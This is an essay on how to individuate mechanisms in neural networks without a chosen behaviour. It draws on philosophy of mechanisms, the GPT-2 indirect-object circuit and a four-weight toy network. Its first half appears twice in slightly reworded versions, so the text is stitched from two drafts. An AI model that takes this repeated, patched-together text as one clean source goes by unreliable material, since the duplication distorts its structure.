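# What counts as one mechanism in a neural network when no behaviour defines it

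## What a behaviour contributes to the definition of a mechanism

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs by finding the parts responsible and working out how they interact. In this field, a mechanism is a set of parts of a network, together with their organisation, that does some of the network's work. Most studies start with a behaviour that the researcher has chosen, such as adding two numbers, and look for the mechanism behind it. Other researchers use task-agnostic methods, which don't require a behaviour to be chosen first, and hope to produce a list of the mechanisms that the network contains.

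A list of mechanisms needs a rule for deciding what counts as one mechanism and what counts as two. Philosophers call this the problem of individuation. In an ordinary study, researchers settle much of it when they choose which behaviour to explain, often without saying so.

### The parts of a network

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed while the network is in use. Activations are the intermediate results of the calculation for a particular input, so they differ from one input to the next.

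Training depends on a loss, a number that measures how wrong a prediction was. A language model predicts the next token of a text (a word or a piece of one), and its loss on one prediction is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The gradient of the loss lists, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. Training repeatedly moves the weights a small step against the gradient.

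Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. At each position, a head computes how much each earlier position matters and brings in a mixture of the information at those positions. Each layer also has a block, usually called an MLP, that processes every position separately.

A feature is, roughly, a property of the input that a network represents, often as a direction in its activations. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers use the word both for something inside the model, such as a neuron or a direction, and for the thing represented, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the internal item the vehicle and the thing represented the content. A model could have two vehicles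 for one content, so the number of features can depend on which of the two we count.

A circuit is a subgraph of the network's computation that carries out some behaviour. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, represent the network as a directed graph *G* = (*V*, *E*), with neurons as the nodes *V* and weighted connections as the edges *E*. They define a circuit as the minimal subgraph *C* = (*V*<sub>C</sub>, *E*<sub>C</sub>) responsible for a given task. Researchers usually test whether a part belongs in the circuit by ablating it. They remove or weaken the part, for instance by replacing its activation with zero or an average, and see what changes in the output.

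The definition of a circuit includes the phrase "a given task". Without that phrase, "minimal" would be undefined, because a circuit can only be minimal for a particular task.

### A mechanism is a mechanism for something

Philosophers of science began trying to define "mechanism" in the 1990s, mostly with biology in mind, and had many definitions within a decade. In 1996, Stuart Glennan defined a mechanism as a complex system that produces a behaviour through the interaction of its parts. In 2005, William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen defined it as a structure that performs a function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015, last revised in 2024) reports a minimal definition that Glennan and others wrote to capture what the various definitions have in common: a mechanism for a phenomenon is a set of parts, arranged so that their activities and interactions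 are responsible for the phenomenon. This definition drops earlier requirements that the phenomenon recur or serve a purpose, and that the parts be cleanly separable. According to Kaiser's *The Components and Boundaries of Mechanisms*, most philosophers in this tradition count both objects, such as genes or muscle fibres, and the activities of those objects as components.

Every version of the definition includes the phenomenon. What philosophers sometimes call Glennan's Law holds that every mechanism is a mechanism of some phenomenon, and that nobody can identify a mechanism without stating what it does. The phenomenon also sets the boundary, since the mechanism includes everything relevant to the phenomenon and excludes everything else, however close by or firmly attached. An engine's intake valve, for example, belongs to both the mechanism that drives the car and the mechanism that makes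 the noise. These two mechanisms share some parts but not all, and a list of the engine's parts would not show that there are two.

"Relevant" needs a test, and the best-known one comes from the philosopher Carl Craver, who proposed it in 2007 under the name of mutual manipulability. Suppose a system *S* does something, ψ, and a candidate component *x* does something, φ. Then *x*'s φ-ing is a component of *S*'s ψ-ing if

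- *x* is spatially within *S*;
- some ideal intervention on *x*'s φ-ing changes *S*'s ψ-ing;
- some ideal intervention on *S*'s ψ-ing changes *x*'s φ-ing.

Both interventions are familiar in interpretability research. In the intervention from below, researchers ablate a head and watch the behaviour degrade. In the intervention from above, they switch to a prompt that does not require the behaviour and watch the head's activation change.

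The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several problems with the test. The test gives only a sufficient condition, and Craver himself discussed parts that seem clearly relevant but fail it. It treats part and whole as if each could cause changes in the other, although nobody can intervene on the whole alone, because changing what the whole does also changes what its parts do. It also presupposes that *S* already has a boundary that *x* can fall inside. Many critics conclude that mutual manipulability at best describes the evidence for relevance, not relevance itself.

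Craver, Glennan and Mark Povich later proposed, in 2021, that the phenomenon is the turning of certain inputs into certain outputs, and that the components are whatever lies causally between them. This suits neural networks well, since a network is a chain of computations from input to output. But nearly every activation in a transformer lies between the prompt and the predicted token, so this criterion rules out very little until someone specifies which difference in the input and which difference in the output the mechanism is supposed to connect.

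### What the choice settled in one circuit

A well-known circuit in GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, shows how much goes into that specification. Kevin Wang and colleagues described the circuit in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2023). Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, count it among the early work that extended the study of circuits from image models to language models. The behaviour is indirect object identification, in which the model reads a text such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and predicts "Mary". Wang and colleagues traced this to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some heads detect that one name has occurred twice, others use that information to steer attention away from the repeated name, and a last group copies the remaining name to the output.

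First, the choice of behaviour determined the inputs. Every prompt came from a small set of templates with two names, one of them repeated. A broader choice, such as all texts in which the next word is a name that has already appeared, would have been just as legitimate. Many of those texts contain no repeated name, and on them the heads that detect repetition would have contributed nothing. Whether those heads are part of "the mechanism for predicting names" therefore depends on which prompts are chosen.

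It settled the measure of success too. Before a language model outputs probabilities it computes a score, called a logit, for every possible token, and Wang and colleagues measured the difference

logit("Mary") − logit("John").

Anything that raises both names by the same amount cancels out of this expression. A head that contributed only the information that a person's name should come next would therefore score zero and fall outside the circuit, even though the model might well predict "the" without that information. The head would have counted if the metric had been the probability of "Mary" among all tokens.

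The circuit's boundary depends partly on the measure and partly on the ablation method. "Interpretability in the Wild" replaced a head's activation with its average over sentences built on the same templates but with three different names. This average erases which name was repeated but keeps whatever the head carries about the sentence's general structure. Template parsing therefore stayed in place as a background condition, as did the MLP blocks, which were not ablated when the circuit was tested. With all the other heads averaged out, the circuit kept 87 percent of the full model's logit difference. That is good evidence that the circuit's 26 heads matter for this difference on these prompts, but it does not support a broader claim.

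The same circuit shows why ablation can miss relevant parts. When Wang and colleagues removed the heads that copy the name, other heads that had been doing little took over much of the job. If several parts can substitute for each other, removing one may barely change the output, and a researcher who relied on that result alone would leave that part out of the circuit.

### Three decisions with nobody to make them

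If nobody has picked a behaviour, we have a trained model, a large body of text, and the model's prediction for each token.

Without a behaviour to define the mechanism, it is unclear which predictions belong together. The model completes "John gave a drink to" with "Mary", but it also completes a half-finished list, or a surname that appeared two paragraphs earlier. Wang and colleagues could treat all their prompts as instances of one behaviour because they had written them that way. A task-agnostic method has to find groups of related predictions or work without them.

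A behaviour also helps determine which parts of a network belong together, because researchers can test whether each attention head affects it. A single head may be active on thousands of unrelated texts and have a small effect on the output for each, so without a behaviour, researchers need some other reason to group it with certain heads and not others.

The grain is how finely the method divides the model's behaviour or its parts. GPT-2 copies names, copies names in sentences about giving, and copies "Mary" in sentences about giving. Nothing so far determines which of these is the right size for an entry in the list.

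Cognitive neuroscientists have long struggled with similar decisions. In *Cognitive ontology and the search for neural mechanisms*, Francken, Slors and Craver (2022) describe three problems with using the brain to classify the mind's capacities. The operationalization problem is to establish when two tasks call on the same capacity. For example, psychologists measure response inhibition with both the stop signal task, in which people must hold back a movement when a signal appears, and the Simon task, in which people must press a button on one side in response to something that appears on the other. The natural way to find out whether both tasks measure one capacity is to check whether they engage the same neural mechanism. But that requires knowing which differences between two mechanisms matter (the abstraction problem) and what brain activity belongs to the mechanism rather than the background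 (the boundary problem). Answering those questions requires some prior idea of what the capacity is and how tasks bring it out, so the reasoning is circular.

Francken and colleagues call this loop the cycle of kinds. They expect progress to come from going round it repeatedly and adjusting each time. But they think it counts against revising the catalogue of capacities from the brain upwards, with no special attention to behaviour and tasks. If they are right about brains, the ambition of task-agnostic interpretability looks doubtful, since it is to do for networks more or less what they say cannot be done for brains.

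Neuroscientists study the brain through scanners and accidental injuries, while interpretability researchers can read every weight, record every activation and rerun the same input as often as they like. That access removes many practical difficulties, but it probably does not remove the cycle, because the cycle does not come from missing data. Someone who knew every causal fact about GPT-2 would still have to decide which differences between two of its computations make them two mechanisms.

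A language model always has one phenomenon, predicting text with a low loss, and this satisfies Glennan's Law. But the mechanism for that phenomenon is roughly the whole network, so the list of mechanisms would have a single entry.

The structure of the system itself is a more promising substitute for the behaviour. Herbert Simon argued in the 1960s that many complex systems are nearly decomposable, meaning that they consist of clusters whose members interact more strongly with one another than with anything outside. Algorithms can now find such clusters in a network of causes. Simon explained why he expected them with a parable about two watchmakers who keep getting interrupted. One builds stable subassemblies and loses only the one he is working on, while the other builds each watch as a single whole and has to start again. On this view, evolution favours systems built like the first watchmaker's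 watches, because damage to one part does not make the rest fail.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this as a real constraint on how to divide a system, because dividing it where many parts interact leaves researchers without simple generalisations about how the pieces fit together. The constraint is harder to rely on for neural networks. Training by gradient descent is not much like Simon's example of assembling a watch under interruption, and researchers have to find out case by case whether the trained networks are clustered. Even perfect clustering would not settle how finely to divide a network, because Simon expected clusters inside clusters, and an algorithm that finds several levels of them gives no reason to stop at one.

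### Lumping and splitting

Craver had argued some years earlier, in *Mechanisms and natural kinds* (2009), that the problem is more basic than missing tasks. The paper criticises a popular theory of natural kinds, the groupings that are supposed to exist in nature whether or not anyone has drawn them. According to that theory, a set of properties forms a kind when some mechanism keeps the properties occurring together. The mechanism was supposed to remove human choice from classification. Craver replied that human choice still enters when we decide which mechanisms define kinds, whether two mechanisms are of the same type, and where one mechanism ends and another begins.

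Sullivan, in *Long-term potentiation*, works through the argument using memory. Neuroscientists once treated memory as one kind of thing. Studies of brain damage then showed that declarative memory, for facts and events, depends on structures in the medial temporal lobe, while procedural memory, for skills, depends on the basal ganglia. Neuroscientists therefore split memory into two kinds. They seemed to be following the rule that each kind has only one realizer (the physical structure that does the job), so two realizers mean two kinds. Craver (2004), in *Dissociable realization and kind splitting*, had already explored limits on that inference, using this division of memory as one of two examples.

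If researchers really applied the rule, they would have to split memory into more than two kinds. The evidence for the split came from human and animal brains, which differ in anatomy. Even within one species and a single experiment, no two hippocampi have the same shape, number of cells, number of connections or concentrations of molecules. Any of these could count as a difference in the realizer. Counting them all would give as many kinds of memory as there are animals, while counting too few would hide real sub-kinds. Researchers choose a level of detail between these extremes to suit what they want to explain, predict or change, and in Craver's words their verdicts "rely ineliminably on judgments by people (in concert)".

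The argument applies to networks almost unchanged. Two predictions by the same model hardly ever involve identical activations, even when the prompts differ only by a single name. Counting every difference in activations would give each prediction its own mechanism, while ignoring all of them would make the whole model one mechanism. Every interesting answer lies between these extremes, so it depends on deciding which differences to ignore.

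A shared name for the phenomenon does not guarantee agreement either, as Sullivan's own case illustrates. Long-term potentiation is a lasting increase in the strength of a connection between neurons after repeated stimulation. In the classic experiments of 1973, Tim Bliss and Terje Lømo looked for three signs of it, and all three appeared together in only 29 percent of their experiments. They concluded that two independent mechanisms were involved. Laboratories later produced the effect with different patterns of stimulation, and Sullivan had found that one enzyme pathway responded differently depending on the pattern. Researchers who thought they were studying one phenomenon may therefore have been studying several. Interpretability researchers run a similar risk when they study "the same" behaviour with different prompts.

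None of this makes the divisions arbitrary. The usual reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls something like a default view, is that people choose the question and the causal facts then determine the answer. This view is called perspectival realism. For example, someone may be interested in a kidney for its role in regulating blood pressure or in balancing salt and water. Once they have chosen, whether a given cell contributes is an objective matter, and they can be wrong about it. They can also be wrong about the phenomenon, since it has to exist, and scientists regularly redescribe what they set out to explain after seeing how it works. Craver's position is closer to this view than it may sound. He claimed that the divisions are partly conventional, and in the paper with Francken and Slors he accepts that legitimate kinds must respect the causal structure of things, which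 people can describe more or less abstractly.

I find that the reply has a condition attached that matters a good deal here.

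## What a behaviour contributes to the definition of a mechanism

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs by finding the parts responsible and working out how they interact. In this field, a mechanism is a set of parts of a network, together with their organisation, that performs part of the network's computation. In most studies, researchers choose a behaviour, such as adding two numbers, and then look for the mechanism behind it. Some researchers instead use task-agnostic methods, which don't require a behaviour to be specified, and hope to produce a list of the mechanisms that the network contains.

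To list a network's mechanisms, we need a rule for what counts as one mechanism and what counts as two. Philosophers call this the problem of individuation. In an ordinary study, researchers choose a behaviour to explain and rely on it heavily to decide what counts as one mechanism, often without saying so.

### The parts of a network

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and they stay fixed while the network is in use. Activations are the intermediate results the network computes for a particular input, so they differ from one input to the next.

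Training depends on a loss, a number that measures how wrong a prediction was. A language model predicts the next token of a text (a word or a piece of one), and its loss on one prediction is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The gradient of the loss contains, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. Training repeatedly moves the weights a small step against the gradient.

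Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. At each position, a head computes a weight for each earlier position and brings in a weighted mixture of the information at those positions. Each layer also has a block, usually called an MLP, that processes each position separately.

Roughly, a feature is a property of the input that a network represents, often as a direction in its activations. But Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that researchers use the word both for something inside the model, such as a neuron or a direction, and for the thing represented, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the first the vehicle and the second the content. A model could have two vehicles for one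 content, so the number of features depends on which is being counted.

A circuit is a subgraph of the network's computation that carries out some behaviour. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, treat the network as a directed graph, with neurons as nodes and weighted connections as edges, and a circuit as the minimal subgraph responsible for a given task. To find out whether a part belongs in the circuit, researchers usually ablate it and see what changes in the output. Ablating a part means removing or weakening it, for instance by replacing its activation with zero or an average.

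The definition of a circuit already includes the phrase "a given task". Without that phrase, the definition would not specify what a circuit must be minimal for.

### A mechanism is a mechanism for something

Philosophers of science began trying to define "mechanism" in the 1990s, mostly with biology in mind, and had many definitions within a decade. In 1996, Stuart Glennan defined a mechanism as a complex system that produces a behaviour through the interaction of its parts. In 2005, William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen defined it as a structure that performs a function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015, last revised in 2024) gives a minimal definition that Glennan and others drew up to capture what the rest have in common. It says that a mechanism for a phenomenon is a set of parts whose activities and interactions are organized so that they are responsible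 for that phenomenon. This version drops earlier requirements that the phenomenon recur, that it serve a purpose, and that the parts be cleanly separable. According to Kaiser, in *The Components and Boundaries of Mechanisms*, most philosophers in this tradition count both objects, such as genes or muscle fibres, and the activities of those objects as components.

Every version of the definition includes the phenomenon. Philosophers sometimes call this Glennan's Law: all mechanisms are mechanisms of some phenomenon, and nobody can identify a mechanism without stating what it does. The phenomenon also fixes the mechanism's boundary. The mechanism includes whatever is relevant to the phenomenon and excludes everything else, however close by or firmly attached. For example, an engine's intake valve is part of both the mechanism that drives the car and the mechanism that makes the noise. These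 mechanisms overlap but have different parts, and a list of the engine's parts would not reveal that there are two mechanisms.

"Relevant" needs a test, and the best-known one comes from the philosopher Carl Craver, who proposed it in 2007 under the name of mutual manipulability. Suppose a system *S* does something, ψ, and a candidate component *x* does something, φ. Then *x*'s φ-ing is a component of *S*'s ψ-ing if

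- *x* is spatially within *S*;
- some ideal intervention on *x*'s φ-ing changes *S*'s ψ-ing;
- some ideal intervention on *S*'s ψ-ing changes *x*'s φ-ing.

Interpretability researchers intervene from below when they ablate a head and observe that the behaviour degrades. They intervene from above when they switch to a prompt that does not elicit the behaviour and observe that the head's activation changes.

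The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several problems with the test. It gives only a sufficient condition for relevance, and Craver himself discussed parts that look clearly relevant but fail it. It treats part and whole as if each could cause changes in the other, although nobody can intervene on what a whole is doing without also changing what its parts are doing. It also presupposes that *S* already has a boundary that *x* falls inside. Many critics conclude that mutual manipulability at best describes the evidence for relevance, not relevance itself.

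In a later proposal, from 2021, Craver, Glennan and Mark Povich take the phenomenon to be the turning of certain inputs into certain outputs, and the components to be whatever lies causally between them. This suits neural networks well, since they are chains of computations from input to output. But nearly every activation in a transformer lies between the prompt and the predicted token, so this criterion rules out very little until someone specifies which difference in the input and which difference in the output the mechanism connects.

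### What the choice settled in one circuit

A well-known circuit in GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, shows how much goes into that specification. Kevin Wang and colleagues described the circuit in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2023). Barez, Wu and colleagues, in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), count it among the early work that extended the study of circuits from image models to language models. The behaviour is indirect object identification. After a text such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary". Wang and colleagues traced this to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some heads detect that one name has occurred twice, others use that information to steer attention away from the repeated name, and a last group copies the remaining name to the output.

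First, the choice of behaviour determined the inputs. Every prompt came from a small set of templates with two names, one of them repeated. A broader choice would have been just as legitimate, such as all texts in which the next word is a name that has already appeared. Many of those texts contain no repeated name before that word, and on them the heads that detect repetition would have contributed little. Whether those heads are part of "the mechanism for predicting names" therefore depends on the choice of prompts.

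It settled the measure of success too. Before a language model outputs probabilities it computes a score, called a logit, for every possible token, and Wang and colleagues measured the difference

logit("Mary") − logit("John").

Anything that raises the values for both names by the same amount cancels out of this expression. A head that contributed only the information that some person's name should come next would therefore score zero and fall outside the circuit, although without that information the model might well predict "the" instead. If the experiment had measured the probability of "Mary" among all tokens, such a head would have counted.

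The boundary depends partly on the measure and partly on how they ablated. They replaced a head's activation with its average over sentences built on the same templates but with three different names. This average erases which name occurred twice but keeps whatever the head carries about the sentence's general shape, so template parsing stayed in place as a background condition. They also left the MLP blocks intact when they tested the circuit. With all the other heads averaged out in this way, the circuit kept 87 percent of the full model's logit difference. That is good evidence that the 26 heads matter for this difference on these prompts, but it is not evidence about how GPT-2 handles names in general.

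The same circuit shows why ablation can miss relevant parts. When Wang and colleagues removed the heads that copy the name, other heads that had been doing little took over much of the copying. If several parts can replace each other, removing one may barely change the output, and a researcher relying on that result alone would leave the part out.

### What stays open without a behaviour

Now suppose nobody has picked a behaviour. We have a trained model and a large body of text, and the model makes one prediction for every token in the text.

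Without a chosen behaviour, it is unclear which predictions belong together. The model completes "John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and elsewhere it completes a half-finished list, or a surname that occurred two paragraphs earlier. Wang and colleagues could group all their prompts together because they had written them as instances of one behaviour. A task-agnostic method has to find the groups or work without them.

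Without a behaviour, it is also unclear which parts belong together. A head may be active on thousands of unrelated texts and have a small effect on the model's output for each. Researchers studying a specific behaviour can test whether the head affects it. Otherwise, they need some other reason to group two heads and leave out a third.

The grain, meaning how finely the method divides the model's behaviour or its parts, is also unsettled. GPT-2 copies names, copies names in sentences about giving, and copies "Mary" in sentences about giving. Nothing so far determines which of these is the right size for an entry in the list.

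Cognitive neuroscientists have long struggled with similar decisions. Francken, Slors and Craver (2022), in *Cognitive ontology and the search for neural mechanisms*, describe three problems in classifying mental capacities by studying the brain. The operationalization problem is to establish when two tasks call on the same capacity. For example, psychologists measure response inhibition with both the stop signal task, in which people must hold back a movement when a signal appears, and the Simon task, in which people must press a button on one side in response to something that appears on the other. To find out whether both tasks measure one capacity, researchers would naturally check whether they engage the same neural mechanism. But that requires knowing which differences between two mechanisms matter (the abstraction problem) and what in the brain belongs to the mechanism and what is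 background (the boundary problem). Answering those questions requires some prior idea of what the capacity is and how tasks bring it out, so the reasoning is circular.

Francken and colleagues call this loop the cycle of kinds. They still expect researchers to make progress by going round it repeatedly and adjusting. But they think it is a reason not to revise the catalogue of capacities by starting from the brain, without careful attention to behaviour and tasks. Task-agnostic interpretability aims to do something very similar for networks, so if they are right about brains, that aim looks doubtful.

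Neuroscientists study the brain through scans and accidental injuries, while interpretability researchers can read every weight, record every activation and rerun the same input as often as they like. This access removes many practical difficulties, but probably not the cycle, because the cycle does not come from missing data. Someone who knew every causal fact about GPT-2 would still have to decide which differences between two of its computations make them two mechanisms.

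A language model always has at least one phenomenon, predicting text with a low loss, and this satisfies Glennan's Law. But the mechanism for that phenomenon is roughly the whole network, so a list of mechanisms based on it alone would have a single entry.

The structure of the system itself is a more promising substitute for the behaviour. Herbert Simon argued in the 1960s that many complex systems are nearly decomposable, meaning that they consist of clusters whose members interact more strongly with one another than with anything outside. Algorithms can now find such clusters in a network of causes. Simon explained why he expected them with a parable about two watchmakers who are constantly interrupted. At each interruption, the one who builds stable subassemblies loses only the piece in hand, while the one who builds each watch as a single whole has to start again. By analogy, evolution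 favours systems made of subassemblies because damage to one part does not disable the rest.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this as a constraint on how to divide a system, because researchers who divide it where the parts interact heavily won't find simple generalisations about how the pieces fit together. The constraint is harder to rely on for neural networks. Training by gradient descent is not much like assembling a watch under interruption, so researchers have to find out case by case whether trained networks have clusters. Even perfect clustering wouldn't settle how finely to divide a network, because Simon expected clusters inside clusters, and an algorithm that finds several levels of them gives no reason to choose one level over another.

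### Lumping and splitting

In *Mechanisms and natural kinds*, Craver (2009) argued that human choice affects what counts as one mechanism even when scientists have plenty of tasks to go on. He was criticising a popular theory of natural kinds, the groupings that exist in nature whether or not anyone has drawn them. The theory holds that a set of properties forms a kind when some mechanism keeps them occurring together, and its defenders hoped this would make classification more than a convention. Craver replied that convention is still involved in deciding which mechanisms define kinds, when two mechanisms are of the same type, and where one mechanism ends and another begins.

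Sullivan, in *Long-term potentiation*, illustrates the argument with memory. Neuroscientists once treated memory as one thing. Studies of brain damage then showed that declarative memory, for facts and events, depends on structures in the medial temporal lobe, while procedural memory, for skills, depends on the basal ganglia. So they split memory into two kinds, apparently following the rule that each kind has only one realizer (the physical structure that does the job), so two realizers mean two kinds. Craver (2004), in *Dissociable realization and kind splitting*, had already explored limits on that inference, using this division of memory as one of two examples.

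If researchers consistently applied the rule, they would not stop at two kinds of memory. The evidence for the split came from human brains and animal brains, which differ in anatomy. But even within one species and a single experiment, no two hippocampi have the same shape, number of cells, number of connections or concentrations of molecules. Any of these could count as a difference in the realizer. If researchers counted them all, there would be as many kinds of memory as there are animals, and if they counted too few, they would miss real sub-kinds. They settle somewhere in between, at a level of detail that suits what they want to explain, predict or change. Sullivan quotes Craver's line that such verdicts "rely ineliminably on judgments by people (in concert)".

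The argument applies to networks almost unchanged. Two predictions by the same model hardly ever involve identical activations, even when the prompts differ by a single name. Counting every difference would give nearly every prediction its own mechanism, while ignoring all differences would make the whole model one mechanism. Every interesting answer lies between these extremes and requires deciding which differences to ignore.

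Sullivan's own case suggests that a shared name for the phenomenon does not guarantee agreement either. Long-term potentiation is a lasting increase in the strength of a connection between neurons after repeated stimulation. In the classic experiments of 1973, Tim Bliss and Terje Lømo looked for three signs of it, and all three appeared together in only 29 percent of their experiments. They concluded that two independent mechanisms were involved. Laboratories later produced the effect with different patterns of stimulation, and Sullivan gathered evidence that the response of one enzyme pathway depended on the pattern. Researchers who thought they were studying one phenomenon may have been studying several. Interpretability researchers run a similar risk when they use different prompts to study what they take to be the same behaviour.

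None of this makes the divisions arbitrary. The usual reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents as roughly the default view, is that people choose the question and the causal facts then determine the answer. Someone may study a kidney for its role in regulating blood pressure or in balancing salt and water. Once they have chosen, whether a given cell contributes to that role is an objective matter, and they can be wrong about it. They can also be wrong about the phenomenon, since it has to exist, and scientists regularly redescribe what they set out to explain after seeing how it works. Craver's position conflicts with this view less than it may seem to, because he claimed only that convention plays a part that nobody can eliminate, and the causal facts can still determine much of the answer.

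Causal facts determine which parts of a network are relevant to a phenomenon only once someone has chosen the phenomenon, and a task-agnostic method starts without one. Such a method can still be objective relative to some other rule, stated by its designers, for when two predictions share a mechanism. Researchers have tried rules based on shared computation, shared data and shared parameters. Given the rule, whether two predictions share a mechanism is a fact about the network, but ablation cannot show whether the rule is sensible.

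### How interpretability papers define the word

Recent papers mostly borrow their definitions of a mechanism from philosophers, and these definitions refer to a phenomenon. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka follow Bechtel and Abrahamsen in describing a mechanism as a connected structure that causes some phenomenon through the interaction of its parts. Williams and colleagues use a definition derived from the minimal one, in which a mechanism consists of entities and activities organised to produce or maintain a phenomenon. Barez and colleagues describe the field as studying a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour.

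Some researchers describe their goals in terms that suggest a network has a single correct division, whatever anyone wants to explain. Williams and colleagues quote two earlier surveys, one of which refers to the "ground truth" features of a network and the other to carving networks "at their joints". This assumption affects how researchers interpret their results. When they enlarge the dictionary of features used to describe a model's activations, one broad feature often gives way to several narrower ones. Many treat this effect, known as feature splitting, as a defect of the method, which it clearly is if there is one true set of features to find. But some splitting is to be expected if there are several legitimate levels of description, as there are in biology, where the firing of a neuron is a single step in one mechanism and has a whole mechanism of ion channels beneath it.

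Williams and colleagues favour the second picture, and would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. One division of a model might be useful for controlling its outputs and another for detecting deception. This seems right but incomplete, because it is less help in deciding whether two lists of mechanisms conflict when they differ in length and neither was made for a particular purpose.

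Eric Michaud, who proposed that networks learn skills in discrete units called quanta, acknowledged in 2026 that "mechanism" has no widely used formal definition. The philosophers' minimal definition doesn't provide one, because its terms are deliberately abstract, so that each user can make "phenomenon" and "responsible for" as strict or as lax as the work requires. A task-agnostic method is a computer program, which cannot run until its designers specify those terms, sometimes with only a similarity threshold or a number of clusters.

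## Three criteria of sameness, compared on a network with four weights

In a network with four weights, we can work out by hand how much a similarity threshold decides. Take one with three inputs, *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃, a single output *y*, and weights *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*:

*y* = *a*·*b*·*x*₁ + *a*·*c*·*x*₂ + *d*·*x*₃.

The network multiplies *x*₁ by *b* and *x*₂ by *c*, adds the results, multiplies the sum by *a*, and then adds *d*·*x*₃. All four weights equal 1. For now, exactly one input is on (equal to 1) at a time and the other two are 0. This gives three predictions to compare, and the output is 1 in each.

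### Shared computation

Under the criterion of shared computation, two predictions use the same mechanism if the same algorithm produces both. This network copies each input to the output unchanged, so copying is its only mechanism. But *x*₁ and *x*₂ are each multiplied twice, and *x*₃ only once. If algorithms with different numbers of multiplications are considered different, the network has two mechanisms.

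Whether it should count depends on why someone is asking. Suppose an engineer stores the weights less precisely and each one ends up 1 percent too large. The output is then about 2 percent too large for *x*₁ and *x*₂, and 1 percent for *x*₃. The engineer has a reason to separate the two cases, but someone who only wants to know what the network does with its inputs does not.

Computer scientists have the same trouble with ordinary programs. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, argue that no precise equivalence relation captures what people mean by "the same algorithm". Euclid found the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeated subtraction, while modern textbooks usually use division with remainder. The subtraction version takes more steps but doesn't require knowing how to divide, yet mathematicians call both Euclid's algorithm. Blass and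 colleagues think the answer should depend on the purpose, since someone programming a small device cares about memory and someone writing a proof cares about the underlying idea.

For programs, as for activations, neither ignoring every difference nor counting every difference works well. A later paper with the same main title, *When are two algorithms the same?* (2025), describes both options. If we compare only the functions that programs compute, a fast method for connecting a set of points with the least total weight is the same algorithm as a brute-force search, whereas if we require identical code, renaming a variable produces a new algorithm.

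Shared computation is probably closest to what most people mean by a mechanism. It is also the hardest criterion to automate, because researchers have to know which algorithm produced each prediction before they can compare them.

### Shared data

The criterion of shared data groups by inputs, and it has two senses.

By the criterion of present use, two parts belong to one mechanism if the network needs both on the same inputs, meaning that ablating either one changes the output. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) uses a stricter test of the same type, in which a part is unimportant only if the output stays the same whatever fraction of it is removed. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) takes repeated use on the same inputs as a sign that weights may belong to one mechanism.

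In the four-weight network, setting each weight to zero in turn shows that the output for *x*₁ depends on *a* and *b*, the output for *x*₂ depends on *a* and *c*, and the output for *x*₃ depends on *d*. No two weights affect exactly the same outputs, so a strict rule gives four mechanisms of one weight each. A looser rule could join two weights if at least half of the outputs that depend on either one depend on both. This joins *a* to *b* and *a* to *c*, and leaves *d* alone.

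In the historical sense, two predictions share a mechanism if the same training examples shaped them. Every training example with *x*₁ on changes *a*, and so also changes the prediction for *x*₂. Examples with *x*₃ on change only *d*. So the predictions for *x*₁ and *x*₂ share part of their history, and the prediction for *x*₃ has a separate one.

Suppose the network stays the same but the data change so that *x*₂ and *x*₃ always occur together, leaving *x*₁ by itself and the pair as the only inputs. The pair gives an output of 2 and needs *a*, *c* and *d*. The network now needs *c* and *d* on exactly the same inputs, so even the strict rule puts them in one mechanism. But neither multiplication uses the result of the other, and their results are combined only in the final sum. Setting *c* to zero lowers the output from 2 to 1 and leaves the contribution of *d* unchanged.

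Philosophers know this problem from Rudolf Carnap's attempt in 1928 to construct qualities such as colours from similarities between moments of experience. *New Life for Carnap's Aufbau?* (Leitgeb, 2008) describes what Nelson Goodman called the companionship difficulty, in which Carnap's method misses a quality because the similarities that quality produces do not distinguish it from another. Interpretability researchers can avoid this difficulty by turning on *x*₃ alone and seeing what happens, which Carnap could not do. This may work less well in a language model. If two features occur together in all natural text, any input that separates them is unlike the training data, and the model's behaviour on it may not reflect how the model normally works.

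The two senses of shared data can also give different results. Suppose *x*₂ and *x*₃ occurred in separate examples during training but always occur together in the data that researchers later use to study the network. Then *c* and *d* count as one mechanism by present use but not in the historical sense, because no training example shaped both.

### Shared parameters

Under the shared-parameter criterion, two predictions use one mechanism if they depend on the same weights. When one input is on at a time, as before, the prediction for *x*₁ depends on {*a*, *b*}, the one for *x*₂ on {*a*, *c*}, and the one for *x*₃ on {*d*}. There are three mechanisms if "the same weights" means exactly the same set, but two if sharing one weight is enough.

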